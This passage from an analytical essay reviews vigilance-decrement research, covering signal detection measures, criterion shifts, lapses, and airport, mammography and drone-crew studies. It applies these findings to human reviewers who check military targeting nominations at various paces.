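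### Rarity and the criterion

Baddeley and Colquhoun's 1969 disk experiment is a good test of the compromise because the disks came fast, yet sensitivity (d'), averaged across the groups, held steady. Observers' criterion for reporting a signal rose slightly during the session, and rose more where signals were rare.

The share of signals affected the criterion much more than time did, and scarce signals made observers more cautious. *The vigilance decrement* describes the opposite in its text, with observers becoming more conservative as signals became more common. But its graph shows that c was generally lower where signals were more common, and the graph must be right, because hits and false alarms both rose with the share of signals.

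### Probability matching

Signal detection theory can describe a rising criterion but doesn't explain why it rises. James Deese suggested in 1955 that watchers keep a running average of what they have seen and use it to predict what comes next. In 1978 the psychologist Angus Craig made this account more exact, proposing that people try to report signals about as often as they think signals occur. At the start of a watch they overestimate how common signals are, so they report too many. As they learn the true rate, the number of reports falls towards the number of signals, and detections fall with it. Craig analysed 30 published studies and found strong support for this.

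Suppose a reviewer has a d' of 2 and 10% of nominations are invalid. At first the reviewer expects 20% to be invalid, so they reject 20 of every 100 and catch 81% of the invalid ones. After an hour the reviewer has learned the true share and rejects only 10 of every 100, which lowers the catch rate to 61%. An experimenter would see a steep vigilance decrement, although the reviewer discriminates as well as before and has a more accurate estimate of how many nominations are invalid.

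If the account is correct, the decline should stop once the estimate is right, and training with a realistic share of bad items should mostly prevent it. But the share used in training is often unrealistic. In a recent experiment by Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (*Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*), half the practice items were signals, compared with 20% in the watch itself. A course for reviewers might also include too many bad nominations, since trainees learn little from a hundred good ones in a row.

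On this account, speed matters only if it changes the share of bad nominations. If the stream doubles but the number of bad ones stays the same, their share falls from 10% to 5%, and a reviewer who flags 5% of nominations will catch about 52% of the bad ones. If the share stays at 10%, the catch rate stays at 61% however fast the nominations come.

Craig's account is weaker when applied to targeting, because his watchers saw most of the signals and could learn the true rate. A reviewer who gets no feedback has to estimate the share of bad nominations from the ones they noticed. Every miss lowers that estimate, which would justify even fewer rejections.

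### The argument from missing false alarms

By the 2010s, many psychologists accepted that sensitivity declines in at least some tasks, partly because of the 1995 meta-analysis. Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) attacked this in *A Critical Examination of the Evidence for Sensitivity Loss in Modern Vigilance Tasks*. *The vigilance decrement* sets out their argument, which has four steps:

1. Growing caution lowers hits and false alarms together, whereas a loss of sensitivity lowers hits or raises false alarms.
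2. Modern vigilance tasks are so short or so easy that people make almost no false alarms, even at the start.
3. A false-alarm rate near zero has no room to fall, so growing caution shows up only as fewer hits.
4. Fewer hits with an unchanged false-alarm rate give a lower d', so researchers record a loss of sensitivity that may never have happened.

The effect can be large. Suppose an observer has a true d' of 4 throughout, sees 20 signals and 100 ordinary events in each block, and grows more cautious between the first block and the last. d' can't be calculated from a false-alarm rate of exactly zero, because z(0) is infinite, so researchers usually add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total.

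| | First block | Last block |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 15 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| False alarms | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Corrected hit rate | 15.5 ÷ 21 = 73.8% | 12.5 ÷ 21 = 59.5% |
| Corrected false-alarm rate | 0.5 ÷ 101 = 0.5% | 0.5 ÷ 101 = 0.5% |
| Measured d' | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| True d' | 4 | 4 |

Measured d' falls by 12% although true d' is unchanged, and measured c rises by only 0.2 when true c rises by 0.4. The observer's real false-alarm rate drops from about 4 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10,000, and a hundred ordinary events are too few to detect that change.

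But the same counts could come from a real loss of sensitivity. If the threshold stayed the same and true d' fell from 4 to 3.6, the observer would still be expected to get about 15 hits and then 12, with no false alarms in either block. The example shows only that such data can't settle whether sensitivity fell, not that it never does.

Some researchers tried to avoid the problem by using another measure, A' ("A-prime"), which is supposed to make fewer assumptions about the bell curves. McCarley and colleagues (2021) simulated observers with a fixed d' and found that A' fell whenever the criterion moved away from neutral. Corrected measures like the one in the table were much less distorted in their simulations, but the table shows that they can still mislead when a task is so easy that observers make no false alarms.

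The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from Luna and colleagues (2021). They had many people, some in a laboratory and others online, watch for an arrow that was slightly out of place, and A' fell over time. When they divided the participants by how many false alarms they made at the start, A' fell only among those who made hardly any. It did not fall among those who began with a fairly high false-alarm rate, as Thomson and colleagues would predict.

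### The lure experiment and its critics

Thomson and colleagues also ran an experiment designed to produce more false alarms. Participants saw a series of words and responded to any that named a four-legged animal. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. For the second group, the other words included lures, which named animals without four legs. There were as many lures as targets.

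In Thomson and colleagues' analysis of all the words, both groups grew more cautious and seemed to lose sensitivity. When they compared only targets with lures, the shift towards caution remained but the loss of sensitivity disappeared. People mistook lures for targets often enough that their false alarms could fall along with their hits.

*A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings* (Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues, 2017) mainly objects that an experiment with three kinds of word needs more than one bell curve for non-signals. Objects, lures and targets have separate distributions, giving three values of d' and two possible thresholds. A stable d' between lures and targets therefore doesn't show that d' between objects and targets was also stable. This is correct, but it weakens the experiment less than it might seem to, because telling a lure from a target (a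 duck from a dog) is harder than telling an object from a target (a chair from a dog), and on most theories of lost sensitivity the harder judgment should suffer at least as much.

Fraulini and colleagues also argue that the many easy words would have used up the mental resources people needed to tell lures from targets. If so, d' between lures and targets should have fallen, but it didn't.

Their argument about the floor effect is stronger. Very low false-alarm rates distort measures of both caution and sensitivity, so nobody can use these rates to rule out a loss of sensitivity and still trust the shift in caution. They add that many older studies found a decline in both d' and A'. That agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because growing caution can lower both.

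To support resource theory, Fraulini and colleagues cite studies in which blood flow through the brain slowed as a watch went on, and slowed more when people had to remember a standard than when they could see one. This may answer the complaint that nobody has measured the resource independently. However, blood flow might also slow because people have stopped paying attention, so the slowing doesn't show which mechanism is at work.

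The critics' last complaint was that the task lasted only 12 minutes and that people did it online, wherever they liked. Two of the critics, Hancock and Szalma, later gave the word task to 130 people in a laboratory (*Can vigilance tasks be administered online*, 2019). They replicated the original results with nonparametric and corrected measures, so the online setting was probably not responsible. But the conclusion is still fragile because it depends on the choice of measure.

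The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Thomson and colleagues limited their title to "modern" tasks. Fraulini and colleagues accept that shifts in caution may contribute to the decrement, but think it premature to conclude that sensitivity plays no part.

### Lapses

Caution doesn't fully explain the older data. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, people watched a clock like Mackworth's while pressing a button whenever a light flashed. When they responded quickly to the light, they also detected more clock signals and made fewer false reports. A change in caution would have moved detections and false reports in the same direction, so something else was varying, probably alertness.

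Hit and false-alarm rates can't separate lapses from caution and lost sensitivity, because they are only two numbers, and a model with lapses has four unknowns. Gyles and colleagues write the model roughly as follows:

P("signal") = (1 − L) × Φ((x − k) ÷ s) + L × g

Here x is the strength of the evidence on the screen, k is the threshold, and s is the size of the random error in the observer's judgment, so a larger s means lower sensitivity. L is the lapse rate, and g is the chance that the observer answers "signal" during a lapse. Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a given point.

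The solution is to vary the signal's strength, x, and plot how often people answer "signal" at each strength, which gives an S-shaped curve. Caution slides the whole curve sideways, and a loss of sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses keep the top of the curve below 100%, because an observer who isn't looking will miss even the most obvious signal.

In *Hierarchical Bayesian Psychometric Curves Reveal Mechanisms of The Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley and Yamani proposed using psychometric curves to isolate each mechanism. In their 2021 study, they compared the first and last four minutes of a watch and found that people had become more cautious, lapsed more often and lost some sensitivity. The shift in caution seems to account for most of the fall in detections.

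Later work has given little support to the loss of sensitivity. Román-Caballero and colleagues (2022) fitted the same kind of curve to the arrow data from Luna and colleagues and found more caution and more lapses but no loss of sensitivity. They suggested that McCarley and Yamani's observers had to hold a standard in memory, and that this memory had faded rather than their eyesight. This is close to Parasuraman's distinction between successive and simultaneous tasks, and a reference photograph should help a reviewer because it removes the need to remember the standard.

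*Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, a preprint, most directly challenges the view that fast streams erode discrimination. Its 356 participants watched for pairs of dots that were too far apart. The pairs appeared 40 times a minute against a flickering background, conditions chosen to encourage a loss of sensitivity. The data gave decisive evidence against such a loss, and for more caution, more lapses and fewer "signal" answers during lapses. A reanalysis of an earlier study that had seemed to show a loss of sensitivity attributed that result to a badly specified model.

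Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, ran a preregistered replication and also attributed most of the decrement to caution and lapses. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, reviewed the curve-fitting studies and reached the same conclusion. Three of the four helped collect the arrow data, so their review is not independent. Most of this evidence comes from two groups of collaborators, theirs and McCarley and Yamani's.

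The watches also tend to be short. Gyles and colleagues ran theirs for 12 minutes, whereas Parasuraman's listeners worked for 45. A slow loss of discrimination could easily go undetected in 12 minutes, although some experiments have found a loss within five.

### A monitoring task with numbers

The experiment by Gyles and colleagues resembles office work more than most experiments do. Participants imagined they were guarding a computer network. Every 1.5 seconds they saw four three-digit readings, and they pressed a key if these suggested an attack. Normal readings averaged 490 and hostile ones 510, but the two overlapped so much that even a perfect observer would have had a d' of only 2.

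Among the 180 people analysed, hits and false alarms barely changed between the first four minutes and the last four. The lapse rate rose from about 5% to 7%, while the random error in people's estimates fell slightly. Each change alone would have moved the hit rate by only about one percentage point, and the two roughly cancelled out.

The threshold didn't move either. The instructions had told participants that normal activity usually gives values below 500, so they could remember a number instead of working out their own standard. If that is why they stayed steady, reviewers with an explicit written standard for rejection might be less likely to become more cautious. The steady threshold fits poorly with Craig's account, however, because signals had just dropped from half of all items in practice to a fifth, and people who match probabilities should have raised their threshold.

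The model's lapse estimates are also odd. People in a lapse pressed the key an estimated 70% of the time at first and 56% later, even though someone who has stopped paying attention should usually do nothing. Many of these "lapses" may have been hasty or confused responses, which would make them a poor guide to how often reviewers stop looking.

Claypoole and colleagues (2019) found a much larger loss when people compared pairs of digits and signals made up 2% of items or less. The hit rate fell by about 35 percentage points between the first six minutes and the next six, and sensitivity also fell. Gyles and colleagues doubt such findings of lost sensitivity, because anyone who looks properly at a clear 4 and 5 can tell that they differ by one. Mistakes on this task are probably blunders or guesses, whereas calculating d' relies on the assumption that mistakes come from overlapping evidence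 for signals and non-signals. The same doubt applies to a reviewer who checks coordinates against a list.

### Two experiments by the same group

Skinner and colleagues had people judge whether each image in a stream stayed on the screen for a short or a long time, with ten percent staying for the long time. Participants had to answer for every image, as a reviewer with two buttons does. The criterion rose over time, while d' did not reliably change. Failures to answer also became more common, but they did not account for the rise in the criterion.

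The result is less persuasive because the same group had reported the opposite a year earlier. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, they used a similar task and found that d' fell as the criterion rose. But people in that version responded only to the long images. Skinner and Giesbrecht explain that false alarms are usually rare in such tasks, so the floor effect may have caused the apparent fall in d'.

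Speed could explain the difference just as well. The ordinary images lasted 0.8 seconds in the earlier experiment and 1.64 seconds in the later one, or about 71 and 36 images a minute if there were no gaps between them. d' fell in the fast stream and held steady in the slow one, as we would expect if speed erodes discrimination. Using the two-button task at both speeds could settle the question.

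The studies of lapses have a similar limitation, because *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* and Gyles and colleagues both used a fixed pace of 40 events a minute. They show that people lapse in a fast stream, but not that speed makes them lapse more. If the lapse rate doesn't depend on speed, doubling the rate of nominations doubles the number that go unexamined but doesn't change the proportion.

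### How many bad nominations it takes to measure d'

A targeting cell might hope to settle the question from its own records. It would need to know which nominations were really invalid, and it would need a lot of them. The standard error of d', which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is approximately the square root of this sum:

H(1 − H) ÷ [S × h(H)²] + F(1 − F) ÷ [N × h(F)²]

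H is the hit rate among S signals, F is the false-alarm rate among N non-signals, and h is the height of the standard bell curve at the corresponding z.

Suppose a reviewer with a d' of 2 sees ten invalid nominations and rejects 75% of them on average. The height of the curve at that point is 0.318, so the first term is 0.1875 ÷ (10 × 0.101), or 0.19. The ten invalid nominations alone give an error of about 0.43. Adding 90 valid nominations with a false-alarm rate of 9% raises the error to 0.47.

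For this reviewer, the 20% loss that Swets reported would be a fall of 0.4, which is smaller than the chance error in a single estimate. Comparing the start of a shift with its end requires two estimates, so the error in the difference is about 0.66. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, the cell would need roughly 215 invalid nominations from each period. At six an hour, that is about 36 hours of review at the start of shifts and another 36 at the end.

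Changes in caution are easier to detect than changes in sensitivity because the standard error of c is half that of d'. A change of 0.4 in c takes only about a quarter as many nominations to detect as the same change in d'. This is a reason to be a little suspicious of small studies that found a change in c but not in d', since they would be more likely to detect the change in c even if both had changed by the same amount. The concern is weaker for an experiment with 356 participants and a method for weighing evidence of no change.

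### What each mechanism does to approvals

The mechanisms can let through the same number of bad nominations but differ in everything else. Suppose 100 of 1,000 nominations are invalid, and the reviewer starts the shift with a d' of 2 and a 75% hit rate. Later the hit rate falls to 65%, for one of three reasons. In a lapse, the reviewer presses "approve" out of habit without looking. The last column covers a hypothetical further 100 nominations with obvious errors, for which d' starts at 4.

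| | Invalid nominations approved, of 100 | Valid nominations rejected, of 900 | All rejections, of 1,000 | Obvious errors approved, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of shift | 25 | 83 | 158 | Fewer than 1 |
| More caution | 35 | 48 | 113 | 1 |
| Lower sensitivity | 35 | 135 | 200 | 4 |
| Lapses | 35 | 72 | 137 | 14 |

A cautious reviewer rejects fewer nominations, both valid and bad, so commanders would see fewer valid targets held back and might think the review was going better. Telling the reviewer to reject more readily would bring the hit rate back to 75%, but the reviewer would also go back to rejecting as many valid nominations as before.

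The same instruction would do little about lapses, because it can't affect decisions on nominations the reviewer doesn't take in. To produce the figures in the table, the reviewer would have to lapse on 13% of nominations, about twice the rate that Gyles and colleagues estimated. Anybody who looked properly would catch most of the extra errors. A cell could test for lapses by planting fifty plainly wrong nominations. A reviewer who lapsed this often would approve about seven of them, while one who had only become more cautious would probably approve none.

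## The case that laboratory watches are poor models of professional screening

Most of the experiments on lost sensitivity and growing caution tested students who watched dots, tones or digits for less than an hour at an experimenter's request. Some psychologists doubt that the results apply well to people who judge images for a living. In their view, a reviewer of nominations has more in common with a radiologist than with a student watching a clock hand, so the performance of radiologists and baggage screeners at work is a better guide.

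### What laboratory watches leave out

Robert Mackie raised the objection in 1987, in *Vigilance Research: Are We Ready for Countermeasures?* Employers wanted advice on keeping watchers alert, and Mackie thought researchers were poorly placed to give it. They had studied many artificial tasks that barely resembled real ones, and had few measurements of whether performance declined at work.

Peter Hancock went further in 2013, when he called the vigilance decrement iatrogenic, the medical term for harm caused by treatment. People don't choose to stare at a dull display for an hour, waiting for an event that means nothing to them. An experimenter makes them do it, then treats their failure as a basic limit of human attention. By this argument, though, professionals should show the same decline if their employers impose the same kind of task.

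In a 2015 study by Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler, airline pilots doing routine cockpit monitoring did not get worse at it over long periods, but they still missed things. Other tasks kept interrupting them, and when nothing interrupted them their minds wandered. They tended to daydream when it would do little harm, but if no such moment came they daydreamed anyway.

Critics point to several differences between laboratory watches and professional screening, including the stakes. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) note in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* that volunteers in an experiment know no patient will suffer if they miss a cancer. They also cite evidence that radiologists perform differently in experiments and in clinics.

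Professionals also have more practice. Gawron reports that newly trained operators' performance falls far more over a watch than that of experienced operators, although the novices seem more motivated. However, *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?* found that experience with security footage did not protect operators from missing an unexpected event in plain view. The length of the watch made no difference either, perhaps because people relaxed during the dull part and looked up when something started to happen.

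How long an image stays on the screen may matter more than who is viewing it. An X-ray of a bag stays up until the screener decides, as does a nomination that waits for an answer, so a brief distraction should do little harm. According to the National Academies chapter, people miss fewer signals when the signals stay visible longer, though the benefit levels off at about four seconds.

Workplace displays are also more complicated than laboratory ones, which can help or hurt. In experiments by Adams and colleagues, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout. Jerison had people watch three displays at once, and their detections fell from the first signal. The National Academies chapter calls the conflicting results perplexing and offers no firm explanation.

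### The reply that automation creates more watching

Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and other vigilance researchers reply that work is becoming more like laboratory tasks. When a machine takes over a task, the person who used to do it often stays on to supervise. Parasuraman pointed out in 1986 that instruments may now detect the targets, but the problems of vigilance return when the instruments fail or something unusual happens. By this argument, the job of an analyst who once searched for launchers, and now checks whether software has found real ones, has become more like Mackworth's clock test.

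Watching is also hard work. Gawron quotes a 1996 chapter by Warm, Dember and Hancock, who called the idea that watchers have too little to do "a myth" and described their work as demanding and frustrating. Hancock later called the decrement iatrogenic. His two positions are compatible, since having a task imposed by someone else can be what makes it exhausting.

The reply is convincing about where jobs are heading, but it fits some kinds of nomination review better than others. A reviewer under a veto rule mostly watches a stream and occasionally stops a nomination, much like a person taking the clock test. Review is closer to baggage screening under a consent rule, because the reviewer has to decide on every nomination.

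The reply also doesn't show that performance actually declines in such jobs, and few researchers have checked. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in Medline, a medical database, but found only four in real workplaces. One was a brief Royal Air Force report from 1944, which found a decline after 30 minutes among radar operators searching for submarines and after 45 minutes among those searching for aircraft. The report gave few details of its methods and omitted the number of participants. A later study mixed simulated data into live air traffic and found no decline among 16 radar operators. The other two studies covered baggage screening and breast cancer screening.

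### Airport baggage

A baggage screener's job resembles review under a consent rule. The screener sees one image at a time, must clear the bag or send it for a manual search, and almost never sees a bomb. Airports measure how often screeners catch weapons by adding stored pictures of them to the X-rays of ordinary bags. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, reports that about 1–4% of bags have an added weapon.

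European rules let screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time. They must then take a ten-minute break or switch to another job, such as searching bags by hand. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, trace the limit to laboratory vigilance research, but their only evidence for this is what an airport security expert told them.

Meuter and Lacherez (2016) used one international airport's records of these added weapons to study event rate and time on task together, in sessions of up to 30 minutes. They divided the sessions at the median rate of 5.4 images a minute. The hit rate held steady in the slower sessions. In the faster ones, according to Buser and colleagues, it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. Buser's thesis gives the fall as only 2 percentage points, which matches the 20-minute figure but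 not the 30-minute one. If the 30-minute figure is right, misses roughly doubled, from 6 to 13 in every 100 weapons.

This is the closest match in professional work to the laboratory finding that speed and time do harm together. It appeared at only 5.4 images a minute, or one every 11 seconds, whereas the rule drawn from experiments counts 24 or more events a minute as fast. A cluttered X-ray takes more work than a flash of light, so events per minute may be a poor way to compare the load of different jobs.

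Meuter and Lacherez could measure hits but not d', because the airport's system did not let them count false alarms. The fall in hits could therefore have occurred because screeners became more reluctant to report threats rather than worse at detecting them.

### A four-month trial of longer sessions

Buser and colleagues then tested longer sessions at an international airport. They randomly assigned screeners to two groups and analysed the 41 who completed at least eight sessions. Twenty-two could screen for up to 60 minutes, and 19 kept to about 20 minutes. The study ran for 18 weeks, and excluding the first two left 2,376 sessions and more than 436,000 images. The screeners worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint and had at most 20 seconds per image.

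The average hit rate was almost identical in the two groups, at 85.5% with longer sessions and 85.7% with shorter ones. This comparison is weaker than it seems because the "60-minute" sessions lasted only 35 minutes on average. Within the longer sessions, more time and higher load together again lowered the hit rate. Buser and colleagues' reported effects imply roughly the following hit rates for midday sessions. "Early" and "late" mean one standard deviation before and after the average moment in a session, and "low" and "high" load mean one standard deviation below and above the average load.

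| Images per minute | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 87% | 88% |
| Average | 87% | 85% |
| High | 87% | 81% |

The small drop at average load could easily be chance. Only about 15% of images came at a load as high as the bottom row's, so reducing the load would have raised this airport's overall hit rate only slightly. A targeting cell that permanently doubled its stream might spend most of its time at loads that high.

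As sessions went on, hits fell, and screeners also decided faster and stopped a smaller share of all bags. Buser and colleagues connect this to a theory that Rubinstein proposed in 2020, in which people save effort by working faster and reporting fewer targets. This theory explains the pattern better than a pure loss of sensitivity does. But many of the bags that screeners stopped did contain something forbidden, such as a bottle of water, so the share of bags stopped is not a false-alarm rate, and this study couldn't measure d' either.

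Another problem is that both airport studies measured load as the number of images a screener judged per minute, which depends on the screener as well as on the queue of passengers. A screener who rushes judges more images and so appears to have a heavier load. Some of the harm attributed to load may therefore come from haste, although a long queue might well cause the haste.

The screeners also had more slack than laboratory watchers. They averaged about seven images a minute and 3.6 seconds per image, so they spent only about 25 seconds of each minute deciding. A reviewer with a permanent backlog would not have these gaps.

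### Screeners whose sensitivity was measured

Buser's thesis also describes a laboratory study that recorded false alarms. Seventy-one professional screeners each took an hour-long test twice, several weeks apart, with weapons or bombs in one-eighth of the images one time and half the other. One group worked without stopping, and the other rested for ten minutes after every 20 minutes of work. Buser used da, a version of d' for cases where the two bell curves have different widths.

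Screeners did not lose sensitivity in either group. If anything, da rose slightly after the first 20 minutes. Screeners who saw threats in an eighth of the images became more reluctant to report one in the second 20 minutes and then levelled off, while those who saw threats in half the images became more willing to report one. Buser had told them the shares in advance, but they needed about 20 minutes of experience to adjust. This fits Craig's account of probability matching, and it suggests that telling a reviewer the true share of bad nominations is not enough.

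The study shows that professionals can keep their sensitivity for an hour at a pace they largely control, but it doesn't test whether they would keep it at a pace set by a machine. The stakes are also lower than in real screening, because a missed bomb in a test harms nobody.

### Mammograms

The largest experiment on the question comes from English breast cancer screening, where two readers examine each woman's mammograms, usually in batches. If readers become less accurate towards the end of a batch, two who follow the same order will both be at their worst for the same women. If one reverses the order, each woman near the end gets at least one reader who is still fresh, so the two should disagree more often and detect more cancers between them.

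Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether two readers detect more cancers when they view a batch in different orders. The trial involved 360 readers at 46 centres and nearly 1.2 million women, and a computer chose the order of each batch at random. Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women when the orders differed and 0.87% when they matched. Recalls for further tests and disagreements between readers also barely changed. The researchers had hoped to detect cancer in an extra 0.05 percentage points of women, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference, from −0.02 to 0.04, excludes a gain that large.

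The trial measured detection and recall, not d'. It was also a fairly gentle test of endurance, since a typical batch had 35 cases and took about 21 minutes at the median pace of 36 seconds per case. Only 16 of the 46 centres hid the first reader's decision from the second, so some second readers may have followed the first instead of judging independently. NIHR's *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't decline over time*, a summary from the public body that funded the trial, limits the findings to programmes in which two readers examine each case separately.

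Individual readers recalled fewer women as a batch went on, but their detection of cancer did not decline. Applied Radiology's *U.K. Study* reports that this pattern continued for up to 60 cases, and that the researchers therefore thought batches of up to 60 were likely to be beneficial.

Many readers worked through several batches in a row, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues could examine much longer sessions in their 2024 reanalysis. They counted 20 minutes without a recorded decision as a break and followed readers for up to 200 cases afterwards, which took most readers more than two hours. This time they could also calculate d' and the criterion, because medical records showed which women had developed cancer within three years of an all-clear.

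| | Start of session | 100th case | 200th case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled for tests | 4.66% | 3.69% | 3.24% |
| Average time per case | 74 seconds | 61 seconds | 55 seconds |

Readers became faster and more cautious about reporting cancer, but d' did not fall. The reversed batches largely rule out the possibility that the women later in a session were easier to judge, because readers recalled fewer women as they went on, whichever end of the batch they started from.

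### How much room the mammography result leaves

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that there was no significant decrement, but their estimate is compatible with a small one. For every five further cases, the odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998, with a confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 100 cases, this compounds to a fall in the odds of about 4%, with an interval from an 11% fall to a 2% rise.

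A Norwegian study seems to contradict the English one. It covered 610,104 women and 148 radiologists, and found that detected cancers fell by 5% over the first 100 cases while false recalls fell by 19%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues point out that the Norwegian radiologists may have set difficult cases aside for later, and that the study left out missed cancers. But the 5% fall is very close to the best estimate from England, so the two studies differ more in statistical significance than in the change in detection they found.

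Greater caution alone could produce a loss of about this size. English readers correctly cleared 95.3% of women without cancer among the first 30 cases of the day and 96.5% among cases 91 to 200. Under the equal-width bell curves of the basic theory, a reader who starts by detecting 80% of cancers and grows more cautious by that amount would then detect 76%, with d' unchanged. This may be a good trade in a screening programme. For every 1,000 women, the Norwegian radiologists made 10 fewer false recalls and detected 0.2 fewer cancers. In targeting, it could be a bad trade if a wrongful strike is much worse than a missed target.

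Mammography is also a nearly ideal example for the critics. The image stays in view, and readers can take as long as they reasonably need and decide when to rest. They read at least 5,000 cases a year, and their centres review cancers that screening missed, so they eventually learn about some of their errors. A targeting reviewer may have few of these advantages. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues expect their results to apply mainly to self-paced work in radiology and pathology.

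The field studies therefore support the critics in settings where professionals control their own pace. Hits do fall over time when images come quickly, as in the busiest baggage sessions, but nobody has shown that sensitivity also falls.

### Half an hour against a twelve-hour shift

The time scale also makes laboratory results hard to apply to a military shift. According to the National Academies chapter, the decline is complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15. That decline would be over within the first 5% of a twelve-hour shift.

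Suppose a reviewer's hit rate falls steadily from 80% to 70% in the first half-hour and then stays there. The average would be 72.5% over an hour-long experiment. Over twelve hours without a break it would be 70.2%, almost the same as if the reviewer had started at 70%. The average over a shift therefore depends mostly on the level at which performance settles, and the early fall that so many experiments measured hardly affects it.

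This changes which laboratory findings matter. If a fast stream lowers detections throughout the watch, as in Loeb and Binford's experiment, the effect could last all shift. A steeper decline in the first half-hour matters only if performance also ends up lower than it would with a slower stream.

Few studies go much beyond the first hour. In 2007 Ghylin and colleagues had professional screeners inspect bags in a laboratory for four one-hour blocks. Hits, false alarms and response times were all lower after the first hour, but the sensitivity measure A' did not decline, which again suggests that screeners became more reluctant to flag bags. The mammography data extend to a little over two hours for most readers, so neither study comes close to a tenth hour of work.

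### Fatigue in drone crews

Later in a shift, fatigue becomes a bigger concern than the vigilance decrement. The decrement comes from the task itself and appears within minutes, even in well-rested people. Fatigue builds over hours awake and nights of poor sleep, and depends on the time of day. A short rest can reverse the decrement, as Mackworth found with his half-hour breaks, but a person who has been up all night needs sleep.

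A reviewer at four in the morning, ten hours into a shift, could suffer from both fatigue and the vigilance decrement. One way to separate them would be to give the reviewer half an hour off, then compare their hits with those from the start of the shift. If hits returned to that level, the cause was probably the vigilance decrement, and if they stayed low, it was more likely fatigue. Gawron notes that stimulants such as caffeine and nicotine reduce the vigilance decrement, which suggests that low arousal contributes to both.

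Drone missions can last twelve hours or more, and crews may work through the night, when sleepiness is usually worst towards the end of the shift. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, quote a Predator pilot who described watching a house for twelve hours while "trying to stay awake until someone walks out". He said 90% of the job was pure boredom.

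The pilot was describing a slow stream. Software that sent him a new nomination every minute would have ended his boredom but given him a different problem, so his experience can't show how a faster stream affects a tired reviewer.

Mkrtchyan and colleagues tried to reproduce the slow version. Nine students each supervised four simulated drones in two four-hour sessions, with six targets to find per session. The task required them to be active only 2.1% of the time, but they were active 14.6% of the time, mostly making unnecessary adjustments. On average, they paid no attention to the display about 12% of the time. In an earlier, similar experiment, participants were distracted 44% of the time, and the second-best performer was distracted about as much (45%). When little happens and events can wait, people can look away a good deal without much harm, but a faster stream would leave less time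 for that.

The students knew they would go home after four hours, and Mkrtchyan and colleagues measured how quickly they found and destroyed targets, not d'. The civilian field studies don't fill the gap. In the baggage sessions that Buser and colleagues analysed, hit rates did not differ reliably by time of day, but all the sessions took place between four in the morning and eight in the evening, so they show nothing about the middle of the night. None of these studies tested whether a fast stream affects people more when they are tired, the combination a busy targeting cell is most likely to face.

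### Breaks and rotation

Laboratory studies generally favour breaks, and even very short ones can help. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 clock experiment in which Jenkins interrupted one group for 30 seconds every five minutes. Their detections fell and their responses slowed much less than those of people who worked without interruption. In another 1958 experiment, McCormack found that people responded faster after an interruption at 40 minutes, and that a longer interruption helped more.

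The evidence for breaks is weaker in baggage screening. In Buser's hour-long test, the group that rested for ten minutes after every 20 did no better than the group that worked straight through. In 2019 Chavaillaz and colleagues found no difference in performance between novices given ten-minute breaks, five-minute breaks or breaks at will during an hour of simulated screening. These results don't contradict Jenkins. Buser's screeners had not lost any sensitivity that a break could restore, although those who worked without breaks reported more distress.

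Mammography data suggest that a break can also change how cautious people are. Readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of a day's work, after at least eight hours away, and about 4.7% at the start of sessions following any break of 20 minutes or more. Breaks partly reversed the readers' growing reluctance to recall women, but the rate then declined again. If breaks affected reviewers of nominations in the same way, the reviewers would reject more invalid nominations for a while, and more valid ones too.

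People may also benefit from choosing when to stop. In the four-month airport study, screeners who could end their own sessions reported more engagement than those on the usual schedule, and no more distress. Buser and colleagues acknowledge that these screeners may have felt more engaged because they felt more involved in the research. Fifteen of them answered a questionnaire about session length. On average, they found it hard to continue after about 39 minutes and thought about 32 minutes was ideal, though their answers varied widely. Buser and colleagues suggest allowing 30 to 40 minutes if other airports get similar results.

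The European rule lets screeners rotate to another job instead of resting, and a targeting cell could let its reviewers do the same. Whether rotating works as well as resting probably depends on the other job. In Helton and Russell's experiment, switching to another visual task preserved sensitivity hardly better than continuing the original one. A reviewer who moves from checking nominations to watching drone video may not recover much.

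When reviewers share a stream, breaks also increase the workload of those still on watch, an effect that a study of one person at a time can't measure. Suppose a cell of four reviewers receives four nominations a minute, so that each gets one. If they adopt the European pattern of 20 minutes on and ten off, only two-thirds of them are working on average, and each has to handle one and a half nominations a minute. Their watches are shorter but the pace is higher, and the airport results suggest that time on task does most harm when the pace is high. The cell would need six reviewers to keep the pace at one nomination a minute each.

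## How fast nominations reach a reviewer

One nomination a minute is a convenient pace for examples, but armed forces publish little about how fast nominations actually reach reviewers. Officials and journalists give figures for automated targeting, but many of these figures count the nominations that software generates or the targets that weapons strike. Neither count is an event rate, which we can calculate only if we know how many nominations people reviewed, how many people reviewed them and how long they took.

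### Eighty targets an hour

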